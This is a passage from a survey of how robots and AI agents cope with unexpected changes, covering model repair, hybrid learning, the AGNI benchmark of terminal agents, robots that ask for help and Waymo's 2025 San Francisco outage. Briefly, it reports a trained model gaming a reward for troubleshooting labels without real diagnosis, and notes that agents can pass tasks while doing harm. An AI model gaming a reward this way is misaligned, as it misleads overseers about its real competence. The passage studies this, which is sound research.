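An agent can also write down what it learns about a particular environment. *EvolvingBrain* (2026) gives its agents a template for such notes, with sections on how to check that an action worked and what to do after a failure. With GPT-5.6 Sol, allowing three rounds of revision instead of one raised the success rate from 75.6% to 78.8% on Minecraft tasks and from 65.7% to 68.5% on simulated scientific tasks. The gains were modest, and the experiment did not test whether agents notice when their notes are out of date.

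Knowledge that an agent has acquired for itself can be tested by simulation, much as HYDRA tests its repairs. *One Life to Learn* (2025) describes a system that explores an environment and infers a symbolic model of how it works. The test used three scenarios, each with two plans, and compared the learned model's ranking of the plans with their ranking in the real environment. The paper concludes that the model is accurate enough for basic planning. The test is weak evidence on its own, since random guessing would rank all three pairs correctly one time in eight.

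### What repair cannot find

Suppose the box stopped because it hit a low kerb that the robot couldn't see. The edit to friction still fits the first shove. With friction at 0.5, a shove of 3 metres per second from the same starting point should send the box 0.92 metres, but it stops at 0.41 metres again. No single value for friction fits both shoves, and if the model can't represent a kerb, further searching won't find one.

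This limitation applies to every system described here. Chao and colleagues chose HYDRA's possible edits by hand, including missile ranges, storm areas and the number of hits a target could take. They explain that allowing edits to every variable would make the search too slow. Goel and colleagues say the agent can capture only the novelties it has the means to represent.

A language model could suggest the kerb. *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (2026) proposes a design in which a module uses language models to extend an agent's knowledge, goals and actions when the existing ones can't deal with a situation. The module is kept separate from the agent's normal decisions, which is meant to stop half-finished changes from disrupting its behaviour. The robot could then test a suggested kerb as it would a suggested friction value, by checking whether the new model predicts both shoves. This would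 catch many bad suggestions, but not one that fits the observations so far and fails later.

The search takes longer as the number of possible edits grows. Suppose a model has five values that the robot may change, with 20 alternatives for each, and one simulation takes a tenth of a second. Changing one value at a time takes 100 simulations, or 10 seconds, but trying every combination takes about 4.1 million, or nearly five days. HYDRA avoids most of these simulations by favouring a large change to one part of the model over small changes to many. This works best when only one thing has changed.

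In the simpler military simulator, repairs took between 6.5 and 74 seconds. The severe weather required three repairs over successive battles, because HYDRA could detect only that something had gone wrong somewhere along the route and had to keep a record of the places it had already considered.

HYDRA also starts repairs only after a battle ends, so it lost an aircraft to the longer-range missiles before it could learn about them. Chao and colleagues list repair during a mission as future work. A yard robot can spend a minute searching beside a stationary box, but a car on a motorway would have to reach a safe state before searching.

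## Learning to cope after a change

If a robot cannot explain its observations by editing its model, it has to learn something new, usually by trial and error. Most learning methods need a great many trials, but a robot in trouble may survive only a few.

### Why retraining comes too late

To teach a deployed system something new, engineers normally collect and label examples, retrain the model and send out an update. Liu and colleagues point out that a deployed model usually learns nothing between updates and depends on engineers to start each one. They want agents to learn on the job instead. Their example is a hotel robot that greets guests by name. When it sees a guest it doesn't know, it asks for his name, takes some pictures and learns to recognise him without an engineer's help.

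A hotel robot that gets a name wrong can apologise. But suppose a change in the yard destroys a delivery robot in 10% of encounters. The probability that the robot survives $n$ encounters is $0.9^n$. If retraining needs 50 examples, the robot has about a 1 in 200 chance of surviving long enough to supply them. If five examples are enough, its chance is 59%. (A fleet could share the examples, but would lose about five robots while collecting 50.)

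### Learning only the missing step

When a plan fails, most of its steps may still work. A robot that can't open a new kind of gate can still drive to the gate and, once through, deliver the package. It could therefore use reinforcement learning for the gate and ordinary planning for everything else.

Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022) tested a hybrid of this kind, RAPid-Learn, in the pogo-stick game. RAPid-Learn turns to reinforcement learning whenever a step of the plan fails, whereas the larger agent that Goel and colleagues built later does so only as a last resort. In the hardest test, a rubber tree appears, and the agent can now get rubber only if it stands one block away from the tree, places a tap next to the tree and then extracts the rubber. The agent cannot work out this procedure by reasoning because its planner has no concept of standing one block away from a tree.

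The agent follows its plan until a step does not have the expected effect. It then works out which states it could resume the plan from, and starts a learner that tries only to reach one of them. The learner gains 1,000 points for reaching such a state, but loses 350 if it has made the goal impossible along the way, for example by using up materials. It loses one point for every other move. While exploring, it favours the failed step and new actions. The agent keeps the finished routine and uses it whenever the same step fails again.

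Goel and colleagues compared RAPid-Learn with two agents that had learned the original task by reinforcement learning and continued training after the change. The table gives results for the RAPid-Learn variant with the highest success rate and for the faster of the two comparison agents.

| Change | RAPid-Learn: steps to adapt | Success afterwards | Comparison agent: steps to adapt | Success afterwards |
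|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber comes only from a new tree | 28,500 | 95% | Never settled | – |
| Breaking trees requires an axe | 2,350 | 95% | 98,000 | 90% |
| The crafting table is on fire | 4,400 | 99% | 167,000 | 90% |
| Trees give planks instead of logs | 1,720 | 96% | 68,600 | 93% |
| Axe and fire together (easier versions) | 6,930 | 98% | 176,000 | 93% |

RAPid-Learn's main advantage is speed. Its success rates were only slightly higher than those of the two comparison agents, and choosing its best variant for each row overstates its performance. When trees gave planks instead of logs, its other two variants succeeded in 86% and 87% of episodes, less often than either comparison agent.

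The method would still be slow outside a game. If each step took a second, learning to use the rubber tree would take about eight hours, and someone would have to restore the surroundings after every attempt. The game also gave the agent a new action, placing a tap, when the tree appeared. In a real yard, the agent would not be given that action. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that practice costs much more with real robots, and that the method handles only changes that make a step fail.

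In RAPid-Learn, the new routine remains tied to the failed step. An earlier agent, described in *SPOTTER* (Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2020), turns what it learns into a new planning action. In their puzzle, a ball blocks a locked door, and the planner has no action for moving the ball. The agent explores until it happens to reach a state from which the planner can find a route to the goal. It then learns to reach such states reliably and works out the conditions under which it usually succeeds, which become the preconditions of the new action.

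In the next puzzle, the ball was in the way again, but the goal was a square in the far room. The agent used the new action in its plan without further learning. It had practised for 20,000 episodes on the previous puzzle, whereas agents that used only reinforcement learning needed 800,000 to 1,000,000 episodes to converge. However, Sarathy and colleagues concede that the learned action would not work if the door moved by a single cell.

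### One attempt without restarts

Both hybrids practise over many episodes, and the game resets before each one. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) removed the resets in *You Only Live Once*. In what they call single-life reinforcement learning, an agent with experience from a related environment gets one long attempt at the task in a changed one. They imagine a robot that must retrieve an object from a collapsed building it knew before the disaster.

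The obvious approach is fine-tuning, in which the agent continues its earlier training. It already has a value function, which estimates how much reward each state will lead to, but these estimates are unreliable for states unlike any in its training. If the agent overestimates the value of an unfamiliar state, it may go there and, without the restarts used in ordinary training, wander indefinitely.

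Their method, QWALE, rewards the agent for getting back to familiar states. A second network estimates $q(s)$, the probability that a state $s$ comes from the agent's earlier experience and not from the present attempt. The agent then learns from the adjusted reward

$$r'(s) = r(s) - \log\big(1 - q(s)\big)$$

where $r(s)$ is the ordinary reward for the task. A state with $q = 0.1$ earns a bonus of about 0.1, and one with $q = 0.9$ earns about 2.3. The agent therefore has some guidance even if the task gives no reward until the end. The network also gives more weight to past states with a high value, so the bonus draws the agent towards the goal as well as back to familiar ground.

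Chen and colleagues ran each method ten times on four simulated tasks, with a limit of 200,000 steps. They also tested an imitation method that treats all past states as equally desirable.

| Task | What changed | Fine-tuning: successes | Imitation: successes | QWALE: successes | QWALE: median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring a mug to a target | The mug starts somewhere new | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8,900 |
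| Move a point across a plane | A strong crosswind | 1 | 5 | 8 | 1,700 |
| Make a simulated cheetah run | Hurdles on the track | 5 | 7 | 10 | 68,900 |
| Close a microwave and a cabinet | Both are open at once | 6 | 6 | 8 | 59,300 |

Overall, QWALE succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts, the imitation method in 26 and fine-tuning in 19. With only ten runs, a difference between 9 and 7 successes could easily be due to chance, but the crosswind result is unlikely to be.

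Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, and they modified the cheetah task so that the cheetah could get up after flipping over. Their results therefore apply to a robot that nobody can reset, but not to one that a single failure could destroy. Wray and colleagues object that the agent may be unable to return to familiar situations after an irreversible step. Learning was also slow in some tasks. The cheetah needed 68,900 steps, which would take a robot almost an hour at 20 steps per second.

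### Adapting without forgetting

An agent that learns quickly from a change may lose what it knew before. In a neural network, the same weights support many behaviours, so training on new data can overwrite old skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Goel, Shukla and colleagues warn that an abrupt change can cause so much forgetting that an agent has to relearn its entire task.

The problem can arise even when a robot learns only one number. Suppose a yard robot estimates how strongly its brakes slow it, and updates the estimate $\hat{a}$ after each stop:

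$$\hat{a} \leftarrow \hat{a} + \alpha\,(a - \hat{a})$$

Here $a$ is the deceleration the robot has just measured, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it learns. The true deceleration is 1 m/s² on dry ground and 0.5 m/s² on wet ground, so at its usual speed the robot needs 1.73 metres to stop in the dry and 2.85 metres in the wet.

If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the estimate is still 0.86 after three wet stops, and the robot predicts that it will stop within 1.9 metres, which is dangerously short. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.56 and the predicted distance is 2.6 metres, which is much closer to the true distance. But after three dry stops the estimate is back to 0.95, so the robot's prediction will be almost as wrong at the start of the next shower as it was at the start of the first.

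The robot can avoid this trade-off by storing separate values for wet and dry ground, though it must then recognise which one applies. RAPid-Learn similarly keeps the original step and uses the new routine only when that step fails. The agent therefore always tries the original step first, which would be a bad idea if failing could damage the agent.

QWALE trains on old and new experience together, a common way to limit forgetting. Because its agent only has to finish the task once, the experiments don't show how well the agent would do if the old conditions returned.

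### Breaking one assumption at a time

Agents built on language models can sometimes adapt within a single attempt, without changes to their weights, because they can already do a task in many ways. Singh and colleagues tested this ability in September 2026 with AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a system that changes the environments in which agents work. The agents type commands in a computer terminal to complete tasks such as repairing software or analysing files.

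AGNI builds its tests in five steps.

1. GPT-5.5 attempts an ordinary task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. The model reviews these attempts and lists what they took for granted about what the agent can see, which tools it has, what it may do and how the computer responds.
3. It proposes changes that would break an assumption, then builds the changed environment and writes a new solution for it. The instructions and the standard for success stay the same.
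4. AGNI runs the original solution and the new one in the changed environment. The original must fail and the new one must work.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times and must succeed at least once. The model also checks that successful attempts really dealt with the change and that none of the attempts cheated.

One task is to start a server in the background, but `nohup`, the usual command for this, now gives an error instead of launching it. GPT-5.4-mini hit this error in two runs. In one, it read the log, started the server without `nohup` and passed. In the other, it kept trying commands that included `nohup` and failed.

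Some changes produce no error message. In another task, the agent has to count the log-file lines that contain words such as "ERROR". AGNI stored the files in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search reports zero matches. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini checked the zeros by inspecting the raw bytes and found the cause. In a run of the generally stronger GPT-5.5, the agent also noticed the zeros, but it repeated its searches and concluded that the words were not there.

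Singh and colleagues cite other tests from 2026 that take away an agent's tools, change how the tools work or alter the files in its workspace. Most of these tests use kinds of change chosen in advance, whereas AGNI derives each change from a strategy that has worked.

### The adaptation gap

Singh and colleagues define the adaptation gap as the difference between an agent's success rates on the ordinary and changed versions of the same tasks:

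$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}$$

Seven models were tested on 345 pairs of tasks from three collections, with five attempts at each task. The table shows success rates before and after the change.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
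| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1% → 53.4% | 63.6% → 37.6% | 56.2% → 39.8% |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three collections. Models that did better on ordinary tasks did not always adapt better. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 percentage points before the changes but trailed it by 12 afterwards.

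The gap is easy to misread without the original success rate, because an agent that fails every task has a gap of zero. GPT-OSS-120B's gap on Terminal-Bench 2 was only 14.7 points, but that was more than half of its original success rate.

### Where the agents went wrong

On Endless Terminals, models recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average when the instructions stated the change, with individual models ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. Models told about the change from the start also didn't have to abandon a strategy halfway through, so the recovered share doesn't measure only the difficulty of diagnosis.

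To see where runs broke down, a judge based on GPT-5.5 labelled each step of the runs in which the change was not disclosed.

| Share of runs that reached each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed what had changed | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 detected problems about equally often. GPT-5.5 nearly always went on to find the cause and a way around it, but Grok-4.20 often did not. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

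Models sometimes revised their strategy without first diagnosing the change. Grok-4.20 completed the task in 20% of these runs, compared with 64% of the runs in which it diagnosed the change first. Some changes may have been easier both to diagnose and to overcome, so diagnosis may not be the only reason for the difference.

More reasoning between commands often helped. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high effort.

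### Training agents on changed tasks

Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, to see whether practice with changes would help. They mainly used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the others. The ordinary training set had 8,000 ordinary tasks. The paired set had ordinary and changed versions of 4,000 tasks, and the unpaired set had 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others. The training and test tasks all came from Endless Terminals, but the two groups did not overlap.

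| Training | Ordinary tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 |
| GRPO, unpaired tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| GRPO, paired tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| GRPO, paired tasks, naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

Standard GRPO training mostly taught the model to do ordinary tasks, so the gap between its success on ordinary and changed tasks widened. Training on paired tasks raised success on changed tasks from 11.1% to 29.5%. Also requiring the model to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying raised it to 37.9%.

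ECHO, which also trains the model to predict the terminal's output, reached 26.3% without changed tasks. A better training method might therefore also produce some of the gain that GRPO gets from changed tasks.

Training on changed tasks did not make the model worse at ordinary ones, which is encouraging, but the model practised both kinds in the same training run. An agent that meets a change after deployment learns the new conditions after the old ones, so it risks forgetting what it knew.

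One scheme rewarded the model for behaving like a good troubleshooter by giving it extra credit for trying new fixes after a step labelled as diagnosis or revision. The model used these labels soon after 88.2% of its failures, up from 31.5%, but its success rate on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The scheme rewarded labels and patterns of commands without checking whether the diagnosis was correct, so the model could earn credit without understanding the problem.

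The improvement also carried over poorly to TB-Lite, where the tasks come from a different source. Paired training nearly doubled the success rate on its changed tasks compared with ordinary GRPO training, but only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

### How far the AGNI results can be trusted

GPT-5.5 did every job in building the tests, judged the runs and was also one of the models tested. AGNI discarded any change that GPT-5.5 could not overcome in eight attempts, which favours GPT-5.5 over models that might have handled some of the discarded changes. But the changes also targeted GPT-5.5's strategies, which puts it at a disadvantage. They affected the other models too, since between 91% and 99% of runs on the changed tasks used the component that had changed. It is unclear which bias is larger, so small differences between GPT-5.5 and the other models may not mean much.

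The success rates also don't predict performance in everyday use, because AGNI keeps only changes that break a known solution, and Singh and colleagues selected the final tasks to cover a range of difficulty. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes at least 4 out of 5 for how likely they were to occur in practice, but people might have rated them differently. Long tasks and several changes at once could be much harder. Models stronger than GPT-5.5 have since appeared and may have a smaller gap.

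Mistakes also have little effect on an agent's score in these tests. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can complete a task while wasting resources or doing harm. An agent that deleted the wrong file, restored it and then finished the task could score as well as one that had never touched the file.

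## Relying on people and other machines

A robot that can't work out what has changed may be near a person or another machine that already knows. A worker crossing the yard could probably identify the object in the lane at a glance. Marron and colleagues observe that people often handle unexpected events by relying on each other, and they want designers to prepare autonomous systems to do the same.

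### Seven forms of reliance

Marron and colleagues propose seven forms of social reliance. They focus on the benefits, so the failures in the table's last column are illustrations.

| Form | Information that passes | Who acts on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning responsibility in advance | An agreed list of who must do what | Whoever the list names | The list leaves out the problem that occurs |
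| Imitating others | What others nearby are doing | The robot | The others are wrong, or have different reasons |
| Asking for help | A question and a description of the situation | A person or machine with the right skills | Nobody answers in time, or the answer is wrong |
| Accepting unrequested help | A warning, an order or an override | The robot, or someone who moves it | The robot can't understand the helper, or obeys an impostor |
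| Announcing intentions | A planned route or next move | People and machines nearby | The plan changes after someone has relied on it |
| Sharing observations | Hazards, changes to the map, people in need of help | Other machines and their operators | A false report spreads |
| Negotiating | What each side wants and what it can change | Both sides | The robot trades away a limit that it needed for safety |

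Responsibility is easiest to overlook when several parties could act. If an automated taxi can't get an executive to a meeting, the taxi company could send another car, or her employer could send a colleague or arrange a teleconference. Each may assume that the other is dealing with it. Marron and colleagues suggest that formal verification might help find gaps of this kind. A program could check that every listed problem has an owner, but not that the list is complete. (The next section covers formal duties between software agents.)

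A machine can imitate others without anyone explaining what has happened. In the paper's example, a car that finds its lane empty next to a long queue should probably join the queue, because something is likely to be blocking the lane ahead. But drivers may be copying each other. Suppose a driver who decides independently turns round 80% of the time when there is danger and 20% of the time when there isn't. If danger and safety were equally likely beforehand, one car turning round makes the odds of danger 4 to 1. Three independent drivers turning round make them 64 to 1, but if two of them copied the first, the odds are still only 4 to 1. A robot that counts each car as independent evidence will then be far too confident, and if it turns round too, it will mislead the next robot.

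A robot may not detect that it needs help. Marron and colleagues want passers-by to be able to warn it and a control centre to be able to stop it. Even a printed sticker could help someone contact the owners of a stranded robot. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how firefighters deal with a driverless car in their way. They try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may hand control to the firefighters.

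Announcements save time only if people can depend on them. A car that signals from far away that it will stop at a crossing lets pedestrians step out sooner, so once they have, it must stop as signaled. Designers also have to specify which constraints a system may negotiate. A yard robot might be allowed to ask a forklift driver if it can use the forklift's lane for a minute, but not to negotiate its speed near people.

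### When is it worth asking?

A robot can compare the expected cost of acting with the cost of interrupting someone. Let $p$ be the probability that its preferred action is right, $L$ the loss if it is wrong, and $H$ the cost of asking. If the helper is always right, the robot should ask when

$$(1 - p)\,L > H$$

Suppose the yard robot estimates a 95% chance that the box in its lane is empty. Pushing a full box would break £200 worth of glass, and having a worker look would cost £1 in lost time. Pushing the box without a check has an expected cost of £10, so the robot should ask a worker to look. It should push the box without asking only if the chance that it is empty is above 99.5%.

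Helpers make mistakes too. If the worker is wrong 2% of the time, asking costs £1 plus an expected £4 in broken glass, so the robot should act alone once it is more than 97.5% sure. Asking also becomes less worthwhile the longer the robot has to wait for an answer, especially for a car that is blocking a junction.

The rule works well only if the robot estimates $p$ accurately. Language models can assign high probability to wrong answers, so a robot that uses one to plan may not ask when it should.

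### KnowNo and its guarantee

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem with KnowNo, which uses past examples to set how much confidence is enough. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model lists four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option $y$ a confidence $f(y)$.

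KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidences into a set of plausible answers. Engineers collect 400 example situations and label the correct option in each. For every example, they calculate one minus the model's confidence in the correct option, and sort the results from smallest to largest. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st value, because $401 \times 0.85$ rounds up to 341. Call this value $\hat{q}$. In a new situation, the robot keeps the options

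$$C = \{\, y : f(y) \ge 1 - \hat{q} \,\}$$

If $\hat{q}$ is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. When the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one the person meant. When the plastic bowl gets 0.9, it is the only option left and the robot goes ahead. (KnowNo uses a slightly stricter threshold in practice, to allow for an unlucky choice of examples.)

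The set contains the correct option at least 85% of the time, however unreliable the model's confidence scores are. With a poor model, the robot asks for help more often. In the kitchen scenarios, the robot needed help in 86% of cases to reach the target with GPT-3.5, and in 67% with Google's PaLM-2L.

On a real robot arm that sorted toy food, KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks, against a target of 75%. The robot completed 38% when it never asked for help. But with KnowNo it asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. A simpler method based on the model's raw confidence scores asked at 72% of the steps and had about the same success rate.

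The guarantee assumes that people answer correctly, that the text given to the model describes every relevant object, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. The last assumption often failed in the kitchen, where the plan was right in 87% of the trials but the robot completed only about three-quarters of its tasks.

It also assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the 400 examples, and an unexpected event can break this assumption. If someone buys a plastic bowl with a metallic coating, unlike any bowl in the examples, the model might assign "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" a confidence of 0.95, and the robot would start the microwave without asking. The fifth option helps only if the model assigns it enough confidence.

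The guarantee gives little protection against rare events even when they come from the same distribution, because it applies to the average success rate. If 1 situation in 1,000 involves such a bowl, there is a 67% chance that none of the 400 examples does. A robot that succeeded in 85% of ordinary situations and failed with every coated bowl would still have an overall success rate of 84.9%. KnowNo is therefore better suited to ambiguous instructions than to unexpected events. A robot could also ask for help whenever a separate novelty detector raised an alarm, but people would have to deal with the detector's false alarms.

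### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Since KnowNo, driverless taxis have tested asking for help on a much larger scale. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains how the company's cars do it. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a specific question to a remote helper and can use or reject the answer. The helpers don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

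*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, shows that practice varies among seven US companies. Tesla told the senator that its helpers can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Several companies said that their cars often move to a minimal risk condition, typically at the side of the road, when they lose their connection. None of the seven would disclose how often its cars need help, so outsiders can't calculate how many helpers would be enough.

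Help can also make things worse. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote helper a question about whether the bus's signals were on. According to the NTSB, another vehicle then passed the bus, and the helper, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. There was no crash. Waymo told Markey in February that its software can reject a helper's suggestions, but here it had accepted a wrong one.

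The car would have done better to keep waiting. A company could require two helpers to agree when a wrong answer could kill a child. But every such question would take up two people, and both might make the same mistake if they saw the same outdated image.

### When every car asks at once

The number of helpers who are busy on average is the number of questions per minute multiplied by the minutes that each answer takes. Suppose a company has 500 cars, each car asks one question every two hours, and each answer takes a minute. Then

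$$\frac{500}{120} \times 1 \approx 4.2$$

so about 4 helpers are busy. Questions don't arrive evenly, but if they are independent, a company with 10 helpers will have more than 10 questions open less than 1% of the time. That is one helper for every 50 cars, not far from Waymo's ratio.

Now suppose one event means that every car needs help every five minutes. The company needs $500 / 5 = 100$ helpers. With only 10, it can handle 10 requests a minute, so each car gets help once every 50 minutes. If the original five minutes included four minutes of driving and one of help, each car now also waits for 45 minutes. At any moment, 40 cars are driving, 10 are getting help and 450 are standing still.

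Staffing for independent failures works because cars get into difficulty at different times. When failures share a cause, many cars need help at once, and the same cause may also make help harder to provide. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, and helpers can't answer a car without a connection to it. Confusing conditions may also make each answer take longer. If an answer took three minutes instead of one, the company in the example would need 300 helpers.

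Stanford CIS observed that some of the stopped robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so helpers may have needed to free them in a particular order. This is hard if the helpers' system treats every car as a separate case.

### The San Francisco outage

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic signals as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes send a helper a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

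According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator, some traffic signals went dark from noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for human help rose far above their usual level and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most areas the next day.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so the number due to slow answers is unknown. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals successfully, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

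City records show that the delays affected emergency services. SFMTA reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another was in the way of firefighters at the substation. SFMTA counts at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, while Waymo says it knows of two. SFMTA acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the outage.

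The hotline should have been a way around the overloaded helpers. But according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests from cars had delayed its answers on the hotline too.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". This seems right about the individual cars, since asking for confirmation at a junction where the traffic lights are out is reasonable when an answer comes within seconds. But the software's rule for asking was part of the problem. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and had to adapt them to its present scale. A check that causes little delay in a small fleet can cause long delays when hundreds of cars request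 it at once.

### One answer for the whole fleet

Waymo's main remedy was to share information among its cars. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars there no longer need to contact a helper at dark signals, so one person's answer can replace hundreds of identical ones. Staff also get an alert when questions about dead signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner.

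Marron and colleagues proposed a broader kind of sharing, in which cars learn from each other how unfamiliar objects behave. A car could respond properly to a strange farm machine the first time it encountered one, because another car had already observed one working.

Sharing reports spreads mistakes as quickly as correct information. If each of 500 cars wrongly reports a blocked road once in 1,000 hours, the fleet will produce a false report every two hours on average. The company could wait for a second car to confirm each report, but cars with the same software may well make the same mistake. A person who marks the wrong district as blacked out would also misinform every car in it.

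Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company's representatives could not tell the city how many people it had added and would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into the cars' software. A state law required companies, by July 2026, to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds.

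The blackout marker deals with one kind of common failure, but others soon followed. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours (KQED). In November, Waymo suspended service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

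In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, called for the US government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman argued in the same article that regulators should also demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Extra remote operators would shorten the queue of cars waiting for help in a blackout or a flood, but an earthquake could cut the cars off from all of the operators, so the cars also need a way to clear the road without remote help.

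## Handling exceptions in groups of agents

Cars that lose contact with their operators may still be able to help each other, but each car has to identify which other machine to alert about a problem. The same difficulty comes up wherever several robots or programs share a job, because the agent that detects a failure often can't fix it and may need to alert one that can.

### Exceptions inside a program and between agents

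Programmers solved this problem for single programs decades ago. Code that can't finish its work raises an exception, which interrupts the program and passes control to other code, called the handler. *Exception Handling in Multiagent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to John Goodenough, who argued in the 1970s that the code that detects a failure should not decide alone what to do about it. Suppose a yard robot's route planner receives a building number that doesn't exist. The code that called the planner can choose whether to ask the customer for a correction or send the parcel back to the depot, because it has information about the route's purpose that the planner lacks.

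Platon, Sabouret and Honiden (2006) point out in *Challenges in Exception Handling for Multi-Agent Systems* that handing control back to the caller works for the code inside an agent but doesn't cover exceptions that occur between agents. There is no caller between agents because they are peers that exchange messages, and each decides for itself what to do next. A robot can't normally look inside another company's forklift to find out why it stopped, and it can't make the forklift help.

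Each agent may also see only part of the failure. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2025), in *Exception handling in multi-agent oriented programming*, give the example of a patient who emails a doctor and gets no answer because the message never arrived. Only the patient can notice that the answer is missing. If the message arrives but the doctor can't prescribe what the patient asked for, the doctor notices the problem first, but the patient has to deal with it.

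*A Definition of Exceptions in Agent-Oriented Computing* (Platon, Sabouret and Honiden, 2006) defines an agent exception as an event that an agent perceives and itself judges to be unexpected. An event that no agent perceives is therefore not an exception. An event can also be an exception for one agent and routine for another. If the site manager closes a lane on purpose, the closure may still surprise the delivery robot, but the robot only needs to ask the right agent about it.

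*An architecture for exception management in multiagent systems* (Platon, Sabouret and Honiden, 2008) lists the death of an agent among the situations that ordinary software engineering doesn't cover. A dead agent can't report its death, so another agent has to notice.

### A shared service that looks for failures

Mark Klein and Chrysanthos Dellarocas proposed in 1999 that agents could leave exception handling to a shared service. As Baldoni and colleagues describe it, the service adds sentinels to an existing group of agents. The sentinels look for known kinds of failure, question the agents in a fixed language and prescribe a remedy from a library of general procedures. Every agent must be able to report on its own behaviour and change its actions when a sentinel tells it to.

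The service is domain-independent because some failures look the same whatever the agents are working on. Dellarocas and Klein tested it in 2000 on Contract Net, a protocol in which a manager announces a task, contractors bid for it and the manager awards it to one of them. They found that the service handled failures substantially better than the standard techniques and the agents could be simpler.

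Such a gain can come from detecting a contractor's death sooner. In a hypothetical case, a job takes 20 minutes and the contractor dies 5 minutes after starting. A manager that relies on a 30-minute deadline announces the job again at minute 30 and gets the result at minute 50. If a sentinel checks every minute whether the contractor is alive, it detects the death by minute 6, and a replacement can finish by minute 26.

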